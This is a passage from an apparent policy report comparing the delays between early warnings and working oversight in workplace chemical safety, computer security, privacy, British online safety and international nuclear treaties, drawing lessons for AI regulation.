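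OSHA tried once to update the limits together, in a January 1989 rule that set or changed limits for more than 400 substances and again drew heavily on the hygienists' list. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that workers faced a significant risk and that the new limit reduced it as far as was feasible. Most of the old limits came back into force, and officials told GAO that the decision had discouraged them from combining many standards in one rule again.

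### How long OSHA's rules take

GAO measured how long 58 significant OSHA rules issued between 1981 and 2010 took to go from first public notice to final rule. The average was 7 years and 9 months, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. The 15-month rule was the rule the court struck down in 1992. The slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took from 1977 to 1996.

| Rules finished in | Number | Average time |
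|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 5 years 10 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 9 years 10 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 7 years 7 months |

These figures understate the delay because they leave out the years before OSHA gave notice and the rules it started but never finished. In 2012 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that OSHA still had not finished a rule on dust that can explode, nearly six years after federal accident investigators recommended one. Two years after the recommendation, sugar dust had exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. OSHA already had the legal power to issue the rule, and the explosion was the kind of disaster that people expect to lead to action.

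OSHA spends much of its rulemaking time proving that a rule is needed and that companies can afford it. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not first found that the old limit left workers at significant risk. Since then, OSHA has generally estimated the risk in numbers for each substance. A similar burden hampered the Environmental Protection Agency under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Courts also require OSHA to show that every affected industry can meet the rule. To do this, OSHA visits workplaces, but it usually needs the employer's permission. It can also survey employers, but designing a survey and getting the required White House approval takes at least a year. Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months.

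Staff were also scarce. About five people usually worked on a new standard. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 people from its standards office on a rule about strain injuries, which delayed other rules. OSHA finished the rule in 2000, but Congress cancelled it.

Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court set one for nine of the 58 rules, and these took 4 years and 7 months on average, compared with about 8 years and 4 months for the other 49. The comparison probably overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, and judges may be more willing to set a date when much of the work is done.

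### Vinyl chloride and silica

In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich told federal officials that three workers at its Louisville plant had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. All three had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In April OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 parts per million, a tenth of the old limit, and on 4 October it set a permanent limit of 1 part per million. The industry argued in court that its plants could not meet the new limit, but the judges upheld it in January 1975. Most manufacturers met it within about two years, mainly by sealing leaks and removing leftover gas from the plastic. They could then reuse the gas.

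OSHA thus issued a final rule less than nine months after the company's announcement, but more than three years after the first evidence of cancer. That evidence came in 1971, when an Italian doctor published experiments in which very high doses of the gas gave rats tumours. By early 1973 manufacturers also knew of unpublished work in which rats developed the same liver cancer at 250 parts per million, half the legal limit, but they did not tell the government.

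Also in 1974, the government's research institute for workplace health recommended limiting silica dust to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, about half the limit that applied in most factories. Silica is a mineral in sand, stone and concrete. Workers who cut or drill these materials breathe in the dust, which can cause silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. OSHA announced that year that it was considering a new rule, then put the work aside and began again in 1997. In 2011 it sent a proposal to the White House, which held it for two and a half years. OSHA issued the final rule, with the limit recommended in 1974, in March 2016.

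The cause of the harm was clear in both cases. Angiosarcoma is so rare that three cases in one factory could hardly be a coincidence. It was already well known that silica caused silicosis, which had killed hundreds of men who dug a tunnel at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, in the early 1930s. People disagreed about whether the existing silica limit was strict enough, and settling that took long studies of workers whose past exposure was often uncertain. The existing limit also meant that OSHA could put off a new one without leaving workers wholly unprotected. The 42 years are therefore a delay in improving oversight, and should not be counted with the delays for technologies that had none.

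The number of workplaces probably mattered more. A few dozen plants made vinyl chloride or turned it into PVC, and they had engineers who could redesign equipment. Silica dust affected about 2.3 million workers at more than 600,000 workplaces, mostly on building sites. The remedy was fairly simple, since spraying water on a saw blade keeps down most of the dust. But OSHA had to show that the remedy was feasible in dozens of industries, many made up of small firms.

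In 1974 OSHA could also issue emergency standards, a power that later became hard to use. An emergency standard takes effect at once, but OSHA has to replace it with a permanent one within six months. OSHA issued nine emergency standards by 1983, and courts blocked at least part of five. Judges blocked the last one, for asbestos, because they thought OSHA's estimate that it would prevent at least 80 deaths was too uncertain. OSHA issued no more until the Covid-19 pandemic, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked one that required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested.

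Companies can also weaken the case for an emergency rule by acting first. In 2006 OSHA faced calls for one on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that had severely damaged the lungs of workers at popcorn factories. Officials told GAO that they could probably have proved the danger. But manufacturers had quickly improved ventilation and cut the amount of diacetyl they used, which made it harder to argue that a rule was necessary. Where OSHA has no specific standard, it can still penalise an employer who ignores a hazard, but it has to prove that the industry recognises the hazard.

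OSHA could still make a rule quickly after the benzene decision made the law stricter, at least for one substance and when a court ordered it to hurry. It began work on a new limit for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, in January 1982 and finished in June 1984, after the court's order. This suggests that the courts don't explain the whole difference in speed between the vinyl chloride rule, which OSHA made before the benzene decision, and the silica rule, which it made afterwards.

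The Mine Safety and Health Administration did not adopt the 50-microgram limit for silica until April 2024, eight years after OSHA, though a smaller and more specialised agency might have been expected to move faster. It deals with one industry and has to inspect every mine at least twice a year, while OSHA can visit only a fraction of more than 8 million worksites. The mine agency's staff also know current practice better, and courts review its rules less strictly. By 2012 it had issued five emergency standards since 1987, none of them challenged in court.

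## The internet: security testing, emergency response, privacy and online safety

OSHA started with hundreds of standards that other bodies had already written, but nothing comparable existed for computers in the 1960s, when engineers first warned that a machine shared by many users could leak their files. The networks that grew into the internet have since raised at least four problems: insecure products, attacks that spread from machine to machine, misuse of personal data, and harmful online content. Each has its own first warning and its own authorities, so there is no single lag between warning and oversight for the internet as a whole.

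| Problem | First serious warning | Legal or binding power | Working | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing for the US military | April 1967 | January 1981 | 1984 | about 17 years |
| Security of products sold in the EU | January 2014 | December 2024 | due December 2027 | about 14 years |
| Emergency response | December 1973 | none | December 1988 | 15 years |
| Privacy in the EU | 1970 | October 1995 | October 1998 | about 28 years |
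| Online safety in Britain | March 2008 | October 2023 | March 2025 | 17 years |

### Testing computers for the Pentagon

An agency with secret files could once protect them by locking its computer in a vault and running one batch of work at a time. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use the same machine at once from distant terminals. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close military ties, described the security risks this created at a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), he listed wiretapping, copying and the theft of files, and asked whether foreign intelligence services might take an interest in computer networks. His warning was public and specific, though he based it on technical analysis rather than a list of thefts.

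That October the Defense Department set up a task force with Ware as chairman. Its February 1970 report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, concluded that no existing technology could protect secret files on a computer that people without security clearance also used. The department restricted the report for nine years, although by the report's own account everything in it was available in a well-stocked technical library. Officials worried that readers would take it for government policy.

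The Defense Department therefore recognized the problem in less than three years, but others took longer. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, recalls that in the early 1970s banks, companies and military users still expected guards, badges and background checks to be enough. "Tiger teams" of friendly hackers broke into nearly every system they tried. Many clients did not believe the results until they watched someone take over their machine remotely, and some then told themselves that "no one would do that". Repairing the flaws would have cost more than any one client could afford, and few customers pressed the manufacturers to do it.

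The mandate stage took almost eleven years. In 1972 a panel of experts told the Air Force that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year, and proposed a research programme to develop them. According to Lipner (2015), *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, some senior people in the Air Force thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and they never fully funded the main project, which ended in 1976. Later in the decade, Lipner writes, a Pentagon official named Steve Walker pushed through a change of plan. The department would stop paying contractors to build special secure computers and would test the ones that companies sold to everybody. In January 1981 it gave responsibility for computer security to the National Security Agency (NSA), which set up a Computer Security Center to do the testing.

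Set-up took two years and seven months, and would probably have taken longer without earlier work. Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, had drafted a scale of security levels in 1979, and manufacturers had been discussing the idea with officials since then. The centre published its criteria in August 1983, in a volume known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, and rated the first three products in 1984.

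| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another |
| C2 | Individual logins, and a record of what each user does |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on data, with rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | A formal security policy and a clearly structured system |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | As B3, with mathematical proof that the design follows the policy |

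The centre had no authority over manufacturers and could influence them only because the government was an important customer. Even government agencies did not have to buy rated products at first. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. If oversight counts only once it is binding on somebody, the lag for the military was at least 20 years instead of 17.

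### Why ratings went out of date

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* (1988), a guide for manufacturers, describes how the centre evaluated products. A company sent in a proposal describing its business, the product and the likely buyers. If the centre accepted, its evaluators studied the design documents and gave the product a provisional rating, and a review board checked that they had applied the criteria consistently. The company then had to finish the design and stop developing that version. Evaluators analysed the hardware, software and manuals, ran tests, and in some cases tried to break in. The centre then published a report and added the product to a public list.

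Companies that thought they understood the criteria were soon surprised. An early draft had named IBM's security software as an example of C2, but in 1984 the software got only C1. According to Lipner, people said at the time that a new file might still contain data from a deleted one, and that IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the machine too much. Other disputes were about wording. The Orange Book required control over access to "named objects". The people who wrote it had worked together for years and knew what they meant, but most of the evaluators had not been part of that group. By the mid-1980s evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 products, although the criteria required little design documentation at that level, so companies hired staff to write documents that their own programmers did not use.

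In the 1990s the centre expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year, even after a preliminary review had confirmed that the product was ready (*The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*). Higher classes took longer, and one set of devices for securing a military network spent five years in evaluation before it got an A1 rating in 1991. Companies kept improving their products during evaluation, so customers who wanted the rated version might have to buy an old one. The centre eventually let companies carry a rating over to new versions if their own trained staff analysed the changes and a review board agreed.

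Networks caused a worse problem. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that none of the rated computers had been evaluated with network software, although many would be connected to networks. Adding that software cancelled the rating. The Orange Book's basic requirements were fairly general, but the products and the way people used them changed. OSHA's exposure limits, by contrast, went out of date because the law made them hard to change.

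The computer maker Digital Equipment spent most of the 1980s developing a time-sharing system meant to earn an A1 rating. By the time outside customers began full tests in late 1989, many buyers were moving to individual workstations. The company cancelled the project in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. By then only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. The centre issued 76 ratings between 1984 and 1998. Of these, 28 came in 1994 and 1995, when most companies wanted C2 or B1.

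Lipner concludes that the system probably did more harm than good. Commercial customers did not want the secrecy labels that the higher classes required, and by the late 1990s independent researchers were finding that rated products resisted attack no better than others. Lipner was the manager who cancelled Digital's project, and he later worked on security at Microsoft, so he saw the system mainly from the manufacturers' side. But the American body that took over evaluation reached a similar view in 2014, announcing that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. The Orange Book did lead most large manufacturers to add C2 features, which are now ordinary, though the manufacturers might have added them anyway.

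### The Cyber Resilience Act

None of this applied to products for the general public. For these, January 2014 is a better starting date than Ware's 1967 paper, which was about large shared machines and predated household devices with internet connections. That month, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that home routers and similar devices were full of known flaws that nobody was fixing. In October 2016 attackers used hacked cameras and video recorders to knock Twitter, Netflix and other large sites offline for hours.

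The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and it entered into force on 10 December 2024. It covers most hardware and software with a data connection. Its duties start in stages, which the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on approving independent testing bodies apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report attacks and severe incidents |
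| 11 December 2026 | Member states should have enough testing bodies |
| 30 October 2027 | Further technical standards due |
| 11 December 2027 | The whole Act applies |

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty has begun. A manufacturer must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act only on 27 July, about six weeks before the duty began. Some of the technical standards are also due six weeks before the duties they are meant to support. A company can comply without the standards, but it will find compliance harder to prove.

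The Act avoids the Orange Book's main fault, which was tying approval to one frozen version. Manufacturers must fix flaws throughout a product's support period. Most can assess their own products, and only some riskier categories need an outside body. That should prevent queues, but most products will go on sale without an independent examination. Products sold before December 2027 are generally exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, though Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that the reporting duty covers old products too. Many insecure devices will therefore stay in use for years after the lag has formally ended. Britain moved sooner with a narrower law, which since April 2024 has banned the sale of consumer devices that share an easily guessed default password.

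### The Morris worm and the emergency centre

In December 1973 Robert Metcalfe, an engineer on the Arpanet, the military research network from which the internet developed, warned its other users about poor security. People chose easily guessed passwords, and two high school students had recently obtained a password that gave them control of one system. Intruders had also crashed at least two others. The network had few users, who mostly trusted one another, and no organization took on coordinating a response to attacks.

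On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that he wanted to count the machines on the internet, and that the worm infected 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. It got in through flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, and through machines set up to accept logins from certain others without a password. Morris had programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but it sometimes installed another anyway, in case administrators had faked the result. Copies built up until the machines could do little but run them.

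Programmers at Berkeley and other universities worked out how to stop the worm within about a day. Telling everyone else was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network they normally used to communicate. Morris had asked a friend to send anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but most people received them too late. On 8 November the NSA's computer security centre held a meeting about what had gone wrong, and the participants recommended a permanent centre to coordinate responses. By early December the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University.

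CERT therefore started about five weeks after the worm, but fifteen years after Metcalfe's warning. Five weeks was still remarkably fast compared with the eleven years that the Defense Department took to set up its testing centre. DARPA paid for much of the network's development and already had a contract with the software institute at Carnegie Mellon, so it needed no new law. CERT also did not have to decide how secure a computer should be, a question that the Orange Book took four years to answer. It needed experts, a telephone number and a list of people to call. Nobody stood to lose by it, since a site that asked for help did not risk a fine and a manufacturer did not have to withdraw a product.

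For the same reasons, CERT does not meet the definition of working oversight. It could advise manufacturers to fix flaws but could not order them to. For years it usually kept flaws secret until a fix was ready, and critics complained that this gave manufacturers no reason to hurry. In 2000 it began to publish most flaws after 45 days, fixed or not, which gave it some influence but no legal power. The work also grew beyond what CERT could handle, with recorded incidents rising from 132 in 1989 to more than 137,000 in 2003, after which it stopped counting. European manufacturers had no general duty to report that attackers were exploiting their products until September 2026, almost 38 years after the worm.

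Morris was the first person convicted under a 1986 American computer crime law. The court sentenced him to probation, a fine and community service. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, courts tend to fill the gap when a technology has no regulator, but they act after the harm is done and on one case at a time. Morris's conviction put no duty on the companies whose software the worm had exploited.

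### Privacy: ready principles and a long wait

Stronger security does not protect people from the organisation that holds their data. Ware's *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* made this point in 1970. He warned that a company running a data bank for profit might not know or care what its clients did with the information, and he wanted safeguards in place before data banks spread. Other writers, notably the lawyer Alan Westin in 1967, had already raised similar fears, so 1970 is a cautious starting date.

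In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set up a committee on computer records, and Ware became its chairman. Its July 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Ware, 1973), proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice. Under the code, no organisation would be allowed to keep a secret system of personal records. People would be able to see what a record said about them, correct it, and prevent anyone from using it for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations that held the data would have to make sure it was reliable and guard against misuse. The committee wanted Congress to make the code law, with civil and criminal penalties. But it did not ask for a new federal regulator, because it doubted that the public would support one large enough to do the job.

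In the Privacy Act of December 1974, Congress applied most of these ideas to federal agencies and none to companies. Fifty years after the report, the United States still had no general privacy law for business. Some European governments moved faster. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, and Sweden's Data Act of 1973 created an inspectorate that licensed computer files of personal data. In Sweden, the lag was only a few years.

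These national laws created a problem for trade, because a country with strict rules might block data from going to a country with none. In September 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines meant to protect privacy while keeping data moving. Their eight principles resembled the 1973 code but were not legally binding. The EU's Data Protection Directive of October 1995 was binding, and it required every member state to have an independent authority with powers to investigate. Governments had three years to put it into national law, but France took almost nine.

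Even then, penalties could be very small. In January 2014 the French regulator fined Google €150,000, the most it could impose, over the company's privacy policy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In January 2019 the same regulator fined Google €50 million for failing to inform users properly or get valid consent to personalised advertising. If enforcement counts as complete only once penalties are large enough to worry the biggest companies, the lag was nearly 49 years instead of 28. That standard seems too strict, since the older authorities inspected and corrected many smaller organisations.

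The principles changed little between 1973 and 2018, so legislators who wanted a general privacy law had the main ideas in writing the whole time, and an international text from 1980. This suggests that having a solution ready does not speed up legislation, at least where companies profit from the practice and no single disaster makes the harm obvious. Even with regulators already in place, the GDPR took six years and four months to go from the Commission's proposal in January 2012 to application.

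### Online safety in Britain

Britain began with a voluntary body, the Internet Watch Foundation. The industry set it up in 1996, after the police threatened to prosecute internet providers that carried images of child sexual abuse, to find such images and have them removed. The share of known material hosted in Britain fell from 18 per cent in 1996 to under 1 per cent by 2003, though much of the material was simply on servers abroad. The foundation worked well partly because the images were already illegal and no respectable company wanted to keep them.

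Other harms were more disputed. In March 2008 the psychologist Tanya Byron, whom the prime minister had asked to study the risks to children, published a review of the evidence on violent and sexual content, bullying, and sites that encouraged suicide. Her review is a reasonable first serious warning for the wider problem. The government accepted her recommendations at once, but she had mainly proposed voluntary codes. Ministers proposed a general law only eleven years later, under pressure from public anger over the suicide of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of self-harm material on Instagram and Pinterest. Their Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 called for a duty of care, with a regulator to enforce it.

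The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, four and a half years later. Ministers and MPs argued over how far it should reach. One version would have made large platforms deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults. Critics called this censorship, and the government dropped the requirement in November 2022. The prime minister also changed three times during this period.

Ofcom used the wait to prepare. The government said in February 2020 that it was likely to choose Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telephones, as the regulator, and confirmed the choice that December. From November 2020 Ofcom supervised video-sharing sites based in Britain under older European rules, which gave it some practice. It asked for evidence in 2022 and hired staff, some from technology companies. On 9 November 2023, two weeks after the Act passed, it published draft codes on illegal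 content for consultation.

Even so, the main duties did not begin until 17 March 2025, almost seventeen months after the Act, and duties to protect children followed on 25 July. The early work may have saved a year or so on the first drafts, but Ofcom still had to consult on the codes, revise them and send them to Parliament, and it could not complete these steps before it had the legal power.

Ofcom began enforcing the Act quickly, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Several of the largest pornography sites introduced age checks by July 2025. In October Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and in December it fined the operator of 18 pornography sites £1 million for inadequate age checks. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised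 images that the site's chatbot had made of real people. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court, so the Act works better on companies with staff, money or many customers in Britain.

Parliament had first passed a law requiring age checks on pornography sites in April 2017, and the government appointed the British Board of Film Classification as regulator. The board wrote guidance and prepared to start. Ministers postponed the scheme several times, once because they had failed to notify the European Commission of the rules, and abandoned it in October 2019. Although the law and the regulator were both ready, age checks did not take effect until eight years after the 2017 Act.

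### Would earlier rules have helped?

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues uses the internet as a lesson for AI. The original network served a small group of people who trusted one another, and its designers built in little protection. Researchers were already warning about weak security, and the report cites a 1976 article on 339 computer crimes that cost an average of $544,000 each. But officials responded to one incident at a time, and by the time commercial companies took over the network, the flaws had become too expensive to remove. The report quotes an estimate that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP a year as a result, but the range is too wide to be very informative.

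The argument is sound for some parts of the internet, but email and routing are better evidence for it than the Morris worm. The original email system did not check who had sent a message, and networks generally accepted routing information from one another without checking it. In February 2008 a Pakistani company trying to block YouTube within Pakistan took the site offline across much of the world for about two hours. Engineers have added checks to both systems, but the checks won't work well until millions of organisations adopt them. The Morris worm, by contrast, mainly used faulty programs and weak passwords, and administrators fixed the programs within days. A safer network also would not have prevented many of the crimes of the 1970s, since Schafer recalls that those in the popular press were mostly frauds by insiders.

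Others believe the internet grew because governments mostly left it alone. American regulators decided in 1980 not to treat computer services like telephone companies, and in 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that such laws explain much of Silicon Valley's lead over Europe and Asia, where websites faced stricter rules on liability, privacy and copyright. A site with millions of users could hardly have checked every post in advance. But the United States had other advantages, including a large market and plentiful investment. The early internet also depended on some strict rules, such as the one that forced the telephone monopoly to let customers connect their own equipment, including modems.

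The two sides are partly discussing different rules. Protection from lawsuits over users' posts may have helped websites to grow, but that doesn't show that manufacturers needed the freedom to sell insecure software. The Orange Book is a more direct test of early security rules, and it supports caution about them. If the government had required a rating for every computer on the internet in 1990, any rated machine would have lost its rating by connecting. A narrower rule might have done more good and less harm. The Morris worm guessed many passwords from a list of a few hundred common words, which system administrators could have banned in 1988 without an evaluation centre.

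## International oversight: nuclear accidents and the ozone layer

Ofcom could not make an American message board pay a fine, and governments have even less power over a reactor or chemical plant in another country. They can only negotiate treaties, which no government has to sign. Even so, one nuclear treaty came into force six months after the Chernobyl accident, though another, on reactor safety, took ten and a half years.

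### Six months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and that evening the government admitted there had been an accident. No general treaty had required it to disclose it sooner.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, already had the Soviet Union and the Western countries as members. Its Board of Governors held a special meeting on 21 May and asked for two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and the other on helping a country after an accident. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states drafted both treaties between 21 July and 15 August. The agency's General Conference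 adopted them on 26 September.

The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states and would come into force thirty days later. Three states consented on the day it opened for signature, so it came into force on 27 October 1986 (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The assistance treaty followed in February 1987. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer calls this a record for speed among agreements between governments. He may be biased, since he worked for the agency for decades and wrote the book for its fortieth anniversary, but it is hard to think of a faster example.

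The six months are counted from the disaster, but the agency had been working on the problem for much longer. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces the work back to 1959, when the IAEA made a plan for sending help after accidents. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with it in 1963, and in 1967 it sent its members model agreements to copy. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the agency's head, Sigvard Eklund, recommended binding treaties on both notification and assistance, but the Board decided that guidelines would be enough. In 1982, 44 of 56 countries told the agency that they might need outside help in a major accident (GAO, 1985). The notification treaty came about seven years after Eklund's proposal.

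### What the treaty took from the guidelines

The IAEA published its guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and its guidelines on notification a year later. Nineteen countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, had sent experts or observers to the meeting that prepared the notification guidelines. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the Board asked on 21 May 1986 for treaties that took account of both sets of guidelines.

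The drafters borrowed a good deal. IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) recommended reporting any actual or possible release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the treaty uses the same words. The lists of what a country should tell others are also very similar:

| Guidelines, January 1985 | Treaty, August 1986 |
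|---|---|
| Facility involved | Facility or activity involved |
| Nature, time and possible development of the accident | The same, plus its location and cause |
| Characteristics of the release | The same, including quantity, composition and height where possible |
| Weather and water conditions | The same |
| Protective measures taken or recommended | Protective measures taken or planned |
| Results of environmental monitoring | The same |
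| Development and end of the emergency | The same, in later updates |
| Not listed | How the release is likely to behave over time |

Both texts also call for contact points that other countries can reach at any hour. The main change was that the treaty legally bound every country that joined and gave the IAEA the job of passing on warnings, while the guidelines were only advice for neighbouring countries that wanted to make their own arrangements. Countries were to keep the information confidential under the guidelines, but the treaty let them use it freely unless the sender had asked for confidentiality.

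The treaty left out most of the guidelines' more demanding recommendations. The guidelines had recommended that neighbouring countries test their emergency plans together, agree on compatible protective measures and consider evacuating people across the border. They had also suggested a practical trigger for a warning, based on the plant's emergency plan and on whether the planning zone around the plant crossed a border. The treaty has no such trigger and does not define "radiological safety significance". Experts from Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained about this at the closing session.

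The gap still matters. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and researchers traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government gave notice under the treaty. The treaty may not have required a warning, because the levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone.

The experts argued most about nuclear weapons, which the guidelines had not addressed. Many countries wanted the treaty to cover every kind of nuclear accident, but the nuclear powers would not accept a duty to report accidents with weapons. On the last day, the meeting agreed to add an article saying that countries "may" report other accidents. All five nuclear powers then promised to do so voluntarily (Szasz, 1986, *International Atomic Energy Agency*).

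The guidelines therefore probably saved the experts some weeks of technical argument and left them more time for this dispute. But the guidelines had been available for more than a year without governments agreeing on a treaty. The American expert told the closing session that the United States had made a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready until the last few months. Chernobyl made governments willing to agree, and the guidelines helped them do so while they were still willing.

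It also helped that the treaties required little of governments. The Brazilian expert was pleased that they had no financial implications, and the American expert was pleased that neither would by itself require more money for the agency. A duty to report accidents costs a government almost nothing until an accident happens. The Austrian expert found the compromise disappointing, partly because it did not make governments responsible for the harm their reactors caused abroad. Neither treaty let anyone inspect or close a reactor, so they do not amount to working oversight.

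### Twelve years to found the agency

The IAEA had taken much longer to create. In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that the United Nations should deal with atomic energy. The UN set up a commission in January 1946. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. It would be able to punish violations, and no country would be able to veto its decisions. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working.

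The Soviet Union, which was already trying to build a bomb, wanted the opposite order, with countries banning nuclear weapons and destroying the existing ones before they discussed controls. In 1947 it proposed a system of reports and inspections, which Fischer compares to the one most countries accepted twenty years later. The Americans thought it was too weak. The commission held about 200 meetings and gave up in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

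In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, a new agency that would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and keep a bank of nuclear material given by the countries that had it. He told the UN that this could begin without the suspicion that any complete system of worldwide inspection would cause. Eighty-one countries approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and it started work in 1957. Setting it up took about as long as the failed attempt at the more ambitious plan, which had lasted almost four years. The United States offered the bank 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms, but the bank came to nothing.

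The agency developed an inspectorate to check that countries were not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it never had one for safety. Its statute allowed it to require safety measures in the projects it assisted and to send inspectors, and in 1960 the Board authorised up to two safety inspections a year for each project. But the agency never formally appointed a safety inspector, and in 1976 it replaced these inspections with advisory visits, which needed the host country's agreement. The agency did not use its legal power because the governments on the Board preferred to control safety themselves.

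### The safety convention

Governments kept this preference after Chernobyl. IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), written for the conference that adopted the two treaties, reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear plants. The agency's staff had wanted a binding safety treaty since the 1960s. They also had technical material to draw on, a large set of reactor standards that the agency began in 1974 and finished in 1986, with 5 codes and 55 guides. The Board had decided at the start that these standards would only be recommendations, and governments rejected binding rules again once the set was complete.

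Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a safety convention in September 1991. Drafting began in 1992, countries could sign from September 1994, and the convention came into force on 24 October 1996. The drafters left out the agency's codes because they feared that a treaty would freeze standards that needed frequent revision. OSHA's exposure limits suggest that this fear was reasonable, but leaving out the codes also made the convention much less demanding.

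A country that joins must have an independent regulator, license and inspect its civilian power reactors, and report to the other members at least every three years. If it cannot make a plant safe enough, it must close the plant as soon as practically possible. The other members can question its report, but neither they nor the IAEA can order it to act. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have strengthened the duty to upgrade old reactors. At a conference on the proposal in February 2015, the members instead adopted a declaration that was not legally binding.

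The notification treaty is a useful contrast to the safety convention because the same accident prompted both, and the same agency prepared them and had already published technical texts on both subjects. But the safety convention affected how governments ran their plants every day, and repairs or closures could be expensive. In the mid-1990s Lithuania got 83 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, all of it from Chernobyl-type reactors.

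### Inspectors from the industry

American power companies had meanwhile set up their own inspection body. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, overheated and partly melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October a presidential commission urged the industry to develop its own standards of excellence. According to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry fact sheet, the companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident.

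INPO sends teams of experienced staff, some borrowed from other companies, to examine how each plant is run. It rates the plants and shares the results privately with the heads of all the companies. It also collects reports of minor incidents so that other plants can learn from them. The companies had a strong reason to take part, since another accident at the worst plant could have closed the best ones too.

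INPO needed no new law and had no power to close a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an existing government regulator, did have that power, and this probably made INPO more effective. INPO had criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left the following year.

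In Fischer's view, the Soviet nuclear industry seems to have learned little from Three Mile Island. The world's plant operators formed a body like the American INPO only after Chernobyl. This body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, first met in Moscow in May 1989, more than nine years after INPO was founded. It adopted INPO's method of having staff from one plant review another, but the reviews were voluntary at first, and no international regulator backed it.

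In 1982 the IAEA also started a programme of plant reviews, which governments could request. The first team went to South Korea in 1983, and two more countries received teams in 1984. Requests rose after Chernobyl. By the end of 1995, before the safety convention came into force, the teams had made 79 visits to 69 plants, and all but three IAEA members with working power reactors had received at least one. The reviews found problems at many plants, but the inspectors could not make anyone pay for the repairs.

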